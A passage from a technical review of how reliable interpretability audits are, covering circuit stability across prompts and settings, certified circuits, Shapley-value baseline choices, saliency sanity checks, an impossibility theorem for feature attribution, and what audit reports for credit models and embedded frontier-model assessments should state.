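| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SVA, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| SVA, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

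The overall averages aren't quite comparable, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the SVA prompts. For the five rows with all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The perfect score in the last row comes from a circuit with only one edge, and without that row the bootstrap average is 0.50.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But fresh datasets contain sampling noise too. If scores are plain averages, two bootstrap datasets should differ about as much as two fresh datasets of the same size, so the large gap suggests that something else differed, such as the number or type of prompts.

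For Llama on IOI, the bootstrap circuits' predictions differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the fresh-dataset circuits. This is another reason the bootstrap figure of 0.561 may overstate how much a circuit would change if an auditor collected a new set of prompts like those in the fresh datasets. The figure also partly measures the instability of circuits that didn't reproduce the behaviour.

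The index is also coarse for small circuits. With the default settings, the Llama circuits for IOI had seven edges. Two such circuits have an index of 0.40 if they share four edges and 0.56 if they share five, so one borderline edge can noticeably change the average.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets, but they stress that a principled threshold needs wider discussion. In their own bootstrap results, only the one-edge circuit passes. The threshold is also much harder for small circuits to meet, since replacing one edge in a circuit of nine or fewer lowers the index to 0.8 or below. A large enough circuit passes easily, because the index reaches 1 when the circuit is the entire model. An auditor who uses this threshold should therefore fix the circuit's size in advance and report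 how often each edge appears.

### Variation between prompts

Méloux and colleagues also computed exact patching scores for GPT-2 small on IOI and greater-than. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was typically about half the mean. For EAP scores, it often exceeded the mean.

Using more prompts makes an edge's average score more precise, but it doesn't make the score vary less from prompt to prompt. If the standard deviation across prompts is half the mean, the standard error of the average is 5% of the mean with 100 prompts and 1.6% with 1,000. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard errors are 10% and 3.2%. Suppose an edge has a score of 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the others. With enough prompts, its average will be very close to 0.5, although no prompt gives a score of 0.5.

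The extra spread in edge attribution patching (EAP) scores comes from the method's approximation error, and rerunning EAP on the same prompt gives the same score. Using more prompts removes this error only if it averages to zero across prompts. An auditor can check this by computing exact scores for a few edges and comparing them with the EAP scores.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) directly measured how consistent circuits are across prompts in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used EAP-IG to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the top 10% of parts. For each circuit, they then calculated what share of its parts appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. The median share was 88.6% for attention heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% for individual neurons. A neuron-level circuit averaged over 1,000 prompts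 could therefore be estimated quite precisely and still describe very few of those prompts well.

Prompt wording is one cause of this variation. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts on the SVA task in GPT-2 small and found that the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. An average over both groups depends on how many prompts come from each, so an auditor should report a circuit for each template or justify the mix of templates.

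Low overlap between circuits doesn't always mean the model uses a different mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares subject-verb agreement (SVA) circuits from five input conditions. Edges found in at least three of the five circuits recovered, on average, 99.6–103.8% of the accuracy of the circuits made for each condition. Edges found in all five did much worse, so an auditor who keeps only the edges found in every run may discard part of the mechanism.

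### Method settings and the size of the perturbation

Even with the same prompts, the choice of settings can change most of a circuit. Méloux and colleagues compared two ways of combining scores and replacing signals for Llama Instruct on the greater-than task. One produced a circuit of 28 edges and the other a circuit of 10, with only three edges in common. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, though the difference in size alone would have kept it below 0.36. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was preferable on accuracy.

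The choice of edges was far from random, however. Across 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, with many settings varied at once, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared, and seven appeared in over 80% of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues note that the Jaccard index weights all edges equally, so a weighted measure might show a stable core of edges around which others vary.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which is separate from the SHAP study by Hwang and colleagues, reports a similar pattern. Circuits scored 0.27 on its measure of instability across defensible settings, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The paper also reports how often two settings give different statements when circuits are converted into statements for the technical documentation in Annex IV of the EU's AI Act. With only two possible statements, that rate can't go much above 50%,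 so 40% would be close to the worst case.

The size of the perturbation also affects the results. In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the numbers that represent each word, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of about 0.2. Changing the amplitude changes the estimand, much as changing a baseline does, because the edges that respond to a small disturbance may differ from those that respond to a large one.

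### Larger models and attribution graphs

Méloux and colleagues found less stable circuits in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, but larger models don't always give unstable circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.8–1.0 between circuits found using three prompt sets, in GPT-2 and in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Three sets allow only three comparisons per model, so this test is much smaller than one with 100 bootstrap datasets.

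A better scoring method can also help make circuits more stable across prompt samples. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared two scoring methods, EAP-IG and CEAP, on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits were at least as stable overall as EAP-IG's and reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well.

Agreement between methods is a harder test. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. Bootstrapping the prompts for either method would not reveal this disagreement.

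Researchers also build attribution graphs, which use learned features instead of heads and MLP blocks to trace how a model produces one output. These graphs are large, so analysts prune them with thresholds. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned each graph in nine ways and found an average Jaccard index of 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. The nine settings were meant to give varied results, so these figures don't show how much two typical analysts would disagree.

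Parekh's method gives each edge a frequency, the share of threshold settings in which it survives, and keeps the edges that survive in all of them. In a check on 20 prompts, patching the features in this consensus circuit shifted the output toward the expected answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random features. Calculating the frequencies adds only 5.5% to the time it takes to build the graph. However, the frequencies measure sensitivity to the chosen thresholds and have no formal error guarantee, so an edge with a frequency of 100% could still disappear on the next prompt.

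### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against small changes to the prompt set. Its program deletes each prompt with probability $p$, finds a circuit from the remaining ones, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies an edge as part of the circuit if the edge's inclusion rate is above a threshold $\tau$ by a statistical margin that accounts for the limited number of runs. It certifies an edge as outside the circuit if the exclusion rate is above $\tau$, and otherwise makes no decision. The final circuit contains only the edges certified as part of it.

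The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces prompts in $r$ edits. With probability $p^r$, a run deletes every edited prompt and gives the same circuit as before. The edits can therefore lower an edge's inclusion rate by at most $1-p^r$. A rate above $\tau$ stays above one half if $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12$, which gives

$$r = \left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

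For IOI in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts with $p=0.95$ and $\tau=0.90$, which gives a guarantee against nine edits.

They state that the certified circuit doesn't change at all within this limit, but their proof shows only that most runs would still include each certified edge. An edge's inclusion rate could fall from 91% to 60% after nine edits, and the edge would then lose its certificate and drop out of the circuit.

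The larger guarantees, of 42 to 59 edits, have a more serious problem because they delete each of 100 prompts with probability $p=0.99$, so about 37% of runs delete every prompt. An edge can reach an inclusion rate of 85% or more only if the program returns that edge for an empty prompt set or redraws empty sets. Redrawing would break the independence that the formula assumes. With $p=0.95$, fewer than 1% of runs delete every prompt.

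Nine edits is also a small change compared with bootstrap resampling, which leaves out about 37 of 100 prompts, or collecting a new dataset, which may replace them all. The certificate doesn't cover either case. It also doesn't show that the edge scores are accurate, because a method that makes the same mistake on every subset can still get a certificate.

Even so, removing unstable edges seems useful. On the three language tasks, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of the EAP-IG circuits with 38–75% fewer edges. Running the search 1,000 times would normally take 1,000 times as long as running it once. On an image model, Anani and colleagues cut this to 2.4 times as long by storing the scores for each image and averaging them again for each subset. The same shortcut should work for EAP-IG, since its edge scores are also averages, taken over prompts.

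*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides guarantees that cover continuous ranges of inputs rather than edits to a dataset. Anani and colleagues note that its method is limited to small models because it relies on exact verification.

### Tests for a fixed circuit

Shi and colleagues took an earlier step by testing circuits that researchers had already found. Their strictest tests check three properties:

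- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** the circuit has no edge that matters as little as a randomly added one.

Two circuits that researchers built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, one passed independence and minimality, one passed only minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed none. Removing about half of the greater-than circuit's edges did not change how closely it matched the model.

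Passing an equivalence or independence test is weak evidence on its own. Both tests start from the assumption that the circuit has the desired property and reject it only if there is enough evidence against it, so a circuit can pass easily when the test uses few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their tests miss a real failure. A claim of equivalence needs the same tolerance test as a claim of no effect.

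Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with random ones. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit matches the model better than at least 90% of random circuits, and the partial necessity test checks whether removing it does more damage than removing a random one. With 100 random circuits, the circuit must beat at least 96 to pass at the 5% level. The result depends heavily on the size of the random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are much better than chance even though they fail the strict tests.

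These tests take the circuit as given, so they don't measure whether new prompts would have led to a different one. An auditor should at least test the circuit on prompts that weren't used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also uses the bootstrap to estimate how much a circuit's performance varies by chance, and looks for transfer failures between versions of a task that are too large for this variation to explain.

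The performance measure can also add noise. A common measure divides the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.03, the ratio is 3, although the difference is only 0.02. Wu and colleagues found one prompt where the relative error was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges and about 80 for a larger circuit. They attribute such extreme values mainly to a tiny effect in the full model. Reporting the absolute difference alongside the ratio prevents a few such prompts from dominating the result.

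Adding prompts until a circuit looks convincing creates the same problem as sampling until a ranking looks significant. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) addresses this with intervals that remain valid whenever the auditor stops, even when earlier results guide what to test next.

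## Errors that a sampling interval does not show

A confidence interval for an attribution score describes how much the score would vary across reruns of the same procedure, with the model, audited inputs and comparison unchanged. More draws narrow the interval around the quantity the procedure estimates, even if the audit needs a different one. The same problem can arise with TreeSHAP, which has no sampling error when its background is fixed.

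### Different comparisons, different estimands

Suppose a lender's model is linear. Each extra 1,000 of income lowers the predicted default risk by 0.4 percentage points, and each extra 1,000 of debt raises it by 1 point. An applicant earns 40,000 and owes 12,000. The formula for linear models gives these exact Shapley values:

| Background | Average income | Average debt | Score for income | Score for debt |
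|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 35,000 | 8,000 | −2 points | +4 points |
| Approved applicants | 55,000 | 9,000 | +6 points | +3 points |

Compared with all applicants, this person's income lowers their predicted risk, and debt is the main reason the risk is high. Income becomes the main reason when the comparison is with approved applicants, because it then raises the predicted risk. If incomes in each group have a standard deviation of 20,000, a sample of 10,000 background records gives a standard error of 0.08 points for the income attribution. The two 95% intervals are then about −2.2 to −1.8 and 5.8 to 6.2. Both are correct, and a larger sample would not make them agree.

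*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats Shapley values as explaining why a model gave a particular output rather than its average output. The average may not be a sensible comparison, because there may be no possible case with that output. If a model gives half of applicants a risk near 0 and the other half a risk near 1, the average is about 0.5, but no applicant has that risk.

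The rule for filling in absent features also changes the estimand. The interventional rule fills them in without regard to the values of the present features, while the conditional rule takes those values into account. Suppose two yes/no features always have the same value, each is 1 for half the population, and the model outputs $x_1$ without using $x_2$. For a record with both features equal to 1, the interventional rule gives $x_1$ a score of $1/2$ and $x_2$ a score of 0. The conditional rule gives each feature $1/4$, because knowing $x_2$ determines $x_1$.

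If $x_1$ is a postcode band and $x_2$ is ethnicity, the interventional score correctly shows that the model doesn't take ethnicity as an input, while the conditional score shows that ethnicity predicts the model's output. An auditor might want either fact, but each score shows only one of them.

The two rules give the same scores for some models. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses the model $x_1+x_2$, with two features that are always equal, to warn that the conditional rule can mislead. But for any record that can occur in that example, both rules give each feature a score of $x_1-\tfrac12$. Agreement on one model therefore doesn't show that the rules are interchangeable.

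Researchers disagree about whether the conditional or the interventional rule should be the default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional rule as standard, while Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data. Lundberg and Lee's proof that Shapley values are unique doesn't settle this, because it applies only after someone has defined a coalition's value. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* calls the uniqueness result meaningless in practice because the different versions give very different scores.

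Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the sign of a score and the most important feature can depend on whether the method explains a probability, its log-odds or the final decision. The sign can change even in a model with one feature. Suppose half the background records have log-odds of −6 and half have 2, so the average is −2. An applicant at −1 is above average and gets a score of +1. In probabilities, the background records are at about 0.2% and 88%, which average 44%. The same applicant is at 27%, so their score is −17 percentage points.

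Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is correct behaviour. They count it as a failure only if researchers don't state their baseline, or present a score as canonical when it depends on that choice. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) takes the same view of a network that forecasts a simple chaotic system. Changing only the baseline changed which variables appeared to matter, and the paper concludes that neither result was wrong. A variable may look important simply because its value is far from the baseline.

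This reply is right about the income example, where each score is an accurate answer to a different question. But stating the baseline doesn't make it suitable for the audit. Scores measured against k-means centres were very repeatable, even though those centres need not match any real borrower. Circuits in language models can also change with the settings. Nobody can say whether a claim such as "income counted against this applicant" is true without a comparison.

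An auditor can't rely on benchmarks to choose the baseline, because deletion and insertion tests also need a value to replace missing features. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that these tests' ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to that value, so a method could rank first when missing pixels are blurred and lower when they are black.

### Retrained models

Retraining changes the model and therefore its exact scores. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) measured this effect in credit and insurance models. For each of three datasets, they trained 100 models that differed only in their random seed. They also collected 36 of the best models from a search over different model types and settings. They then explained each model's predictions for 1,000 people, using the same 100 background records and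 random draws each time.

The table shows how often two models from the same group gave different explanations. The top-three columns count pairs in which the top three features or the signs of their scores differed. The last two columns count pairs in which at least one feature in either model's top five changed sign.

| Dataset | Top three differ, new seed only | Top three differ, near-best models | Sign change in top five, new seed only | Sign change in top five, near-best models |
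|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 51% | 79% | 9% | 55% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 36% | 60% | 10% | 29% |
| Safe Driver | 43% | 77% | 0.6% | 24% |

Sampling noise probably does not explain most of these differences because the draws were reused, though the noise cancels completely only when two models are identical. Agreement between predictions also did not reliably indicate agreement between explanations, and the two were almost unrelated on the credit card and driver data.

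Changing the training data can also change which features rank as most important. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, trained models to distinguish two types of leukaemia using 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements. Three different splits into training and test data all gave perfect test scores, but the most important genes differed. The explainer used the structure of the trees instead of sampling coalitions, so sampling error doesn't account for the difference.

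Their method, RoSHAP, refits the model on many bootstrap samples of the training data and adds up each feature's absolute SHAP scores in each run. It then ranks the features by

$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which feature $j$ gets a total of zero, $m_j$ is the median of its non-zero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of its totals. A feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 20 if it is never zero. One with a median of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 32, so it ranks higher despite its smaller median.

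In a simulation with 1,000 features, of which ten predicted the outcome, one ordinary SHAP run placed four of the ten in its top 12. RoSHAP placed eight there, whether it used ten refits or 1,000. But the single run may have described its own model accurately. It gave zero importance to the strongest of the ten predictors, which describes the data poorly but could be correct for a model that didn't use that feature.

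*But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes auditing a trained model to learn what it does from scientific inquiry into the process that generated the data. Many models may fit the data almost equally well and give different explanations, so one model's scores are weak evidence about that process.

Refitting the model many times doesn't necessarily solve this. Marx and colleagues created data with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99, and built intervals from the scores of 100 refitted linear models. These intervals contained the true importance only 51% of the time, against a target of 95%. The scores were computed with an exact formula, so sampling draws did not cause the misses. Ridge regression, which they used to fit the models, tends to split importance between nearly identical features, even when only one of them matters. This error can recur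 in every refit, so the scores can be close together and still wrong.

One of their alternatives starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different models are before seeing the data. The program draws a model from this distribution, uses it to generate artificial outcomes, and trains a new model on them. It then measures how far the new model's scores are from the drawn model's known scores. It repeats this many times and makes the interval wide enough to cover about 95% of the errors. On the synthetic data, these intervals contained the true value 96% of the time, but they were about four times as wide as the naive ones.

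A second method used the Bayesian posterior, the range of models that remain plausible after seeing the data. Its intervals were slightly narrower and contained the true value 95% of the time, but this fell to 75% when its prior was centred in the wrong place. The third method needed no prior. Its intervals always contained the true value, but were almost 16 times as wide as the naive ones.

An auditor needs to include the uncertainty from retraining for claims about a training method, such as "models trained this way don't rely on postcode". The same is true if a lender retrains its model every month and wants one audit to cover all the versions. This uncertainty doesn't belong in an interval for one deployed model whose parameters stay fixed. If that model relies on postcode, this affects its applicants even if 99 retrained versions would not use it. RoSHAP could rank postcode low in this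 case, because it ranks features higher when they matter consistently across refits.

### Sanity checks and disagreement between methods

A score can also be precise and reproducible while reflecting little of what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this problem in image classifiers. One replaces the trained parameters with random ones, starting from the output layer. The other trains a new model on randomly shuffled labels. If the attribution map barely changes, it can't be explaining what the original model learned.

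Plain gradients passed both of the randomisation tests that Adebayo and colleagues ran. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because it gave almost the same maps after they randomised the network's parameters. The method involves no random draws, so its standard error is zero despite this failure. Its maps looked convincing partly because they picked out edges in the image, which a simple edge detector can do without a trained model.

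When the model's parameters were random, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs changed, and the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the image's own structure can dominate the map. An auditor who only looks at the map could miss that the model's parameters are random.

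*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the results of these tests depend on the data. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed on tasks designed so that only one of several objects determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) shows that uninformative maps can easily score well, and that the network's strongest signals tend to stay strong when the upper layers are randomised. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a method is informative, and the tests are a poor way to rank methods. A failure on the audited model is still a good reason not to rely on the map.

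Different attribution methods can disagree even when sampling error is small. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six attribution methods to models for four datasets. They ran the sampling methods until more samples made no significant difference, or used far more samples than earlier work had recommended, so sampling noise should explain little of the disagreement they found.

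For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven features, ten of the 15 pairs of attribution methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much more closely on image patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had encountered disagreements between methods in their work. In 86% of responses in a separate study, practitioners either resolved these disagreements with arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

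Much of the disagreement between methods is unsurprising because they estimate different quantities. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the input. The two groups disagreed on the tabular data. The first group measures how sensitive the output is near the input, while the second also depends on the feature's value.

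Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that two methods use the same output, features, baseline and rule for absent features, then measuring each method's approximation error. A disagreement is substantive only if it remains after these checks. Agreement doesn't prove that the methods are accurate, since both can use the same unsuitable baseline.

### The impossibility theorem

Sometimes an auditor's question cannot be answered by checking the scores, however thoroughly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, the method gives each feature the same score as it would if that feature's function were the whole model.

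Suppose an auditor wants to know how the output responds when feature $j$ moves up or down by at most $\delta$ and the other features stay fixed. Take any two candidate answers, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", each written as an exact function of the feature. The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature can take values beyond this range, and the baseline distribution gives some of those nearby outside values a positive probability.
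- The class of possible models is rich enough. For either candidate answer, it must include every model that follows the answer within the range, whatever the other features are, and is a continuous function made of two linear pieces outside it.

Any test that uses only the attribution scores then satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the test's lowest probability of accepting the first answer across all models for which that answer is true. Sensitivity is its lowest probability of rejecting the first answer across all models for which the second is true. A coin flip achieves 50% for both. A test that reaches 90% sensitivity can guarantee at most 10% specificity, which the auditor could match by ignoring the scores and rejecting the first answer at random 90% of the time.

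The reason is easy to see with a single feature, an input of 0 and a baseline of 2. Completeness forces the score to equal $f(0)-f(2)$. The following three models all have $f(0)=0$ and $f(2)=-1$, and change in a straight line between 1 and 2:

| Output between −1 and 1 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Rises as $x$ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Falls as $-x$ | −1 | −1 | 1 |

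A small increase in the feature has no effect in the first model, raises the output in the second and lowers it in the third. The score is exactly 1 for all three models, so an interval around it does not show this difference.

The theorem concerns the worst case over a rich class of models, so it doesn't show that every attribution is useless, and it doesn't apply to a model known to be linear. It is consistent with the meaning of the score, since all three outputs are 1 higher at the input than at the baseline. It doesn't cover plain gradients, which correctly describe sufficiently small changes, or LIME, which isn't complete.

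Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether real networks avoid the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used attribution methods to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Sampling noise could explain some of SHAP's errors but none of those from integrated gradients, which used evenly spaced points. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images.

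*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result that applies even to very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features, so scoring the whole group may work where dividing credit among its members fails.

### Direct tests

An auditor can avoid the theorem's limit by changing the feature and observing the output. To check whether a model is sensitive to one feature, Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying $n$ random values within the range of interest and looking for a change. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, they give the chance of detecting an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ as

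$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, this formula gives a 92% chance for five values. Testing ten features jointly takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to reach a chance above 90%, because the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

This supports the view that a safety claim should not be based on an attribution without a direct intervention test. The case is strongest for claims about whether changing a feature would change the model's behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer study that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain clinical trial eligibility rules had no effect on patient survival. The scores alone can't justify that conclusion, but removing each rule and recalculating the result would test it directly.

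Direct tests cover only the changes that the auditor tries, and changing one field alone may create an applicant who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. An auditor also can't try every combination of changes to a prompt of several hundred words. Attribution scores can help decide what to test first, and the auditor can add some randomly chosen features in case the scores miss something.

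### Audited inputs and deployment

A model may behave differently on inputs that the audit didn't include, even if the audit tested the model directly. Suppose a credit model uses postcode only for self-employed applicants, for whom postcode's absolute score is 0.10. If 2% of 1,000 audited applicants are self-employed, the average is 0.002, with a 95% interval of about 0.001 to 0.003. If the lender then moves into a market where 30% of applicants are self-employed, the average rises to 0.03, ten times the upper end of the interval, although neither the model nor the method has changed.

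If the auditor knows the new share, they can correct the average by giving self-employed applicants more weight. The corrected figure would rest on only 20 people, and its standard error should reflect that. Weighting can't help with a group that is missing from the audit. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which attribution scores were especially unstable for inputs unlike the training data, so explanations for new groups may also be less reliable.

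The auditor should choose the background sample as carefully as the audited inputs, and before seeing any scores, because whoever chooses it can bias the result. *The Explanation Game* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from what the scores mean. It argues that the person asking for an explanation should deliberately choose the reference cases, because those cases are part of the question.

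## What an audit report should state

The main US and EU rules on explaining automated decisions require reasons or explanations, but let lenders and auditors choose how to produce them. The rules don't require error bars on attribution scores.

### Legal rules and official guidance

In the US, Regulation B entitles a refused credit applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. These must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The official commentary accepts several ways of choosing them. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark. The two baselines can lead to different reasons, as with the applicant whose main problem was debt when compared with all applicants but income when compared with approved ones.

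The commentary deals with points-based scorecards, whose averages a lender can calculate without random sampling. Sampling error arises when the lender switches to a model that needs a method like Kernel SHAP. Alice's lender could have sent her either of two letters with no reasons in common, and would struggle to show that either one stated the principal reasons for its decision. The order of the reasons can also matter, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the key factors behind a credit score to be listed in order of importance.

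The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to state the system's accuracy and include information that helps users interpret its output. The accuracy requirement covers the system's performance, not the precision of its explanations. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to rigorous and reproducible evaluations, but the code has no rule on error bars for attributions.

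The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, comes closest to covering uncertainty in attribution results. It recommends measures of uncertainty for performance tests and recommends explaining and validating models, but it doesn't recommend measures of uncertainty for the explanations.

### What assessors of frontier models publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers must submit their publications to OpenAI, which reviews them for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving them. The excerpts don't mention statistical uncertainty.

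In autumn 2026, developers began giving some assessors deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company.

Goodfire's work is the most relevant to attribution because its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the arrangement to contract work. Outside readers depend on the published error estimates because, unlike researchers inside the company, they can't follow up a doubtful circuit with another experiment.

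Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project starting in early December 2026. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These terms cover access and independence but don't commit Transluce to reporting standard errors.

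Apollo Research's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo could use that right to report sampling uncertainty.

Redactions can prevent outsiders from checking a result even when the assessor is open about them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and a standard error would not measure that uncertainty. For a sampled attribution score, though, a developer could often release the number of draws and the standard error without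 revealing the underlying records.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. If those reports included attribution scores, readers would compare one quarter with the next. Suppose a component's score rises from 0.30 to 0.33, and the two estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 0.02. The change has a standard error of about 0.028, so it could easily be noise. The reports should therefore state standard errors for changes as well as for individual scores.

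### Two proposals for reporting attributions

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist (R1 to R10) for studies that use attribution scores. The first three items define the question by specifying the model and its output, the features, and the baseline. The next four cover the method: how it fills in absent features, how it samples paths or coalitions, which mathematical guarantees hold, and how accurate the computation is. The last three cover the evidence: a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the method's known weaknesses in that setting.

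Sampling error falls under R7, which covers the accuracy of the computation. R7 requires the error budget and the corresponding number of samples, integration steps or passes through the network. For sampling methods, it also requires random seeds, variance estimates and convergence diagnostics "where feasible".

Each part of R7 has a different use. A seed lets someone else reproduce a score, including its sampling error, but the variance estimate is needed to tell how large that error is. A convergence diagnostic can reveal errors that stay the same in every rerun, such as the error from using too few path points.

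The stability measure in R9 can't replace the variance estimate. Max-sensitivity, one of the measures the checklist accepts, measures how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. Integrated gradients with fixed, evenly spaced points can have high max-sensitivity and still return identical scores on every rerun on the same input.

Sarpong and Commey fill in the checklist for two illustrative cases. One uses integrated gradients with 200 steps on an image classifier and reports an integration error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps, which is a good use of a convergence diagnostic.

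The other case is less convincing. It reports "no sampling error" for TreeSHAP scores on a credit model with 14 features, but its stated baseline is the training distribution, which it represents with 1,000 reference samples. If those samples are random, they add sampling error to the scores. In the earlier linear credit model, using 1,000 reference samples would give the income score a standard error of 0.25 points.

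Hwang and colleagues want researchers to report a distribution of explanations instead of a single run. They recommend repeating the explanation, summarising how the rankings vary, and comparing that variation with a model of random rankings. In their sample report for Alice, they call a feature part of the "stable core" if it reaches the top three in at least four of five runs, but no feature in Alice's explanation meets that threshold.

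They also simulated sets of five random rankings around a common order. Only 0.2% of the simulated sets disagreed as much as Alice's five runs, while 68% disagreed as much as the runs for the median German Credit applicant. These percentages depend on how much randomness the simulation assumes, and the researchers don't treat them as a universal cut-off.

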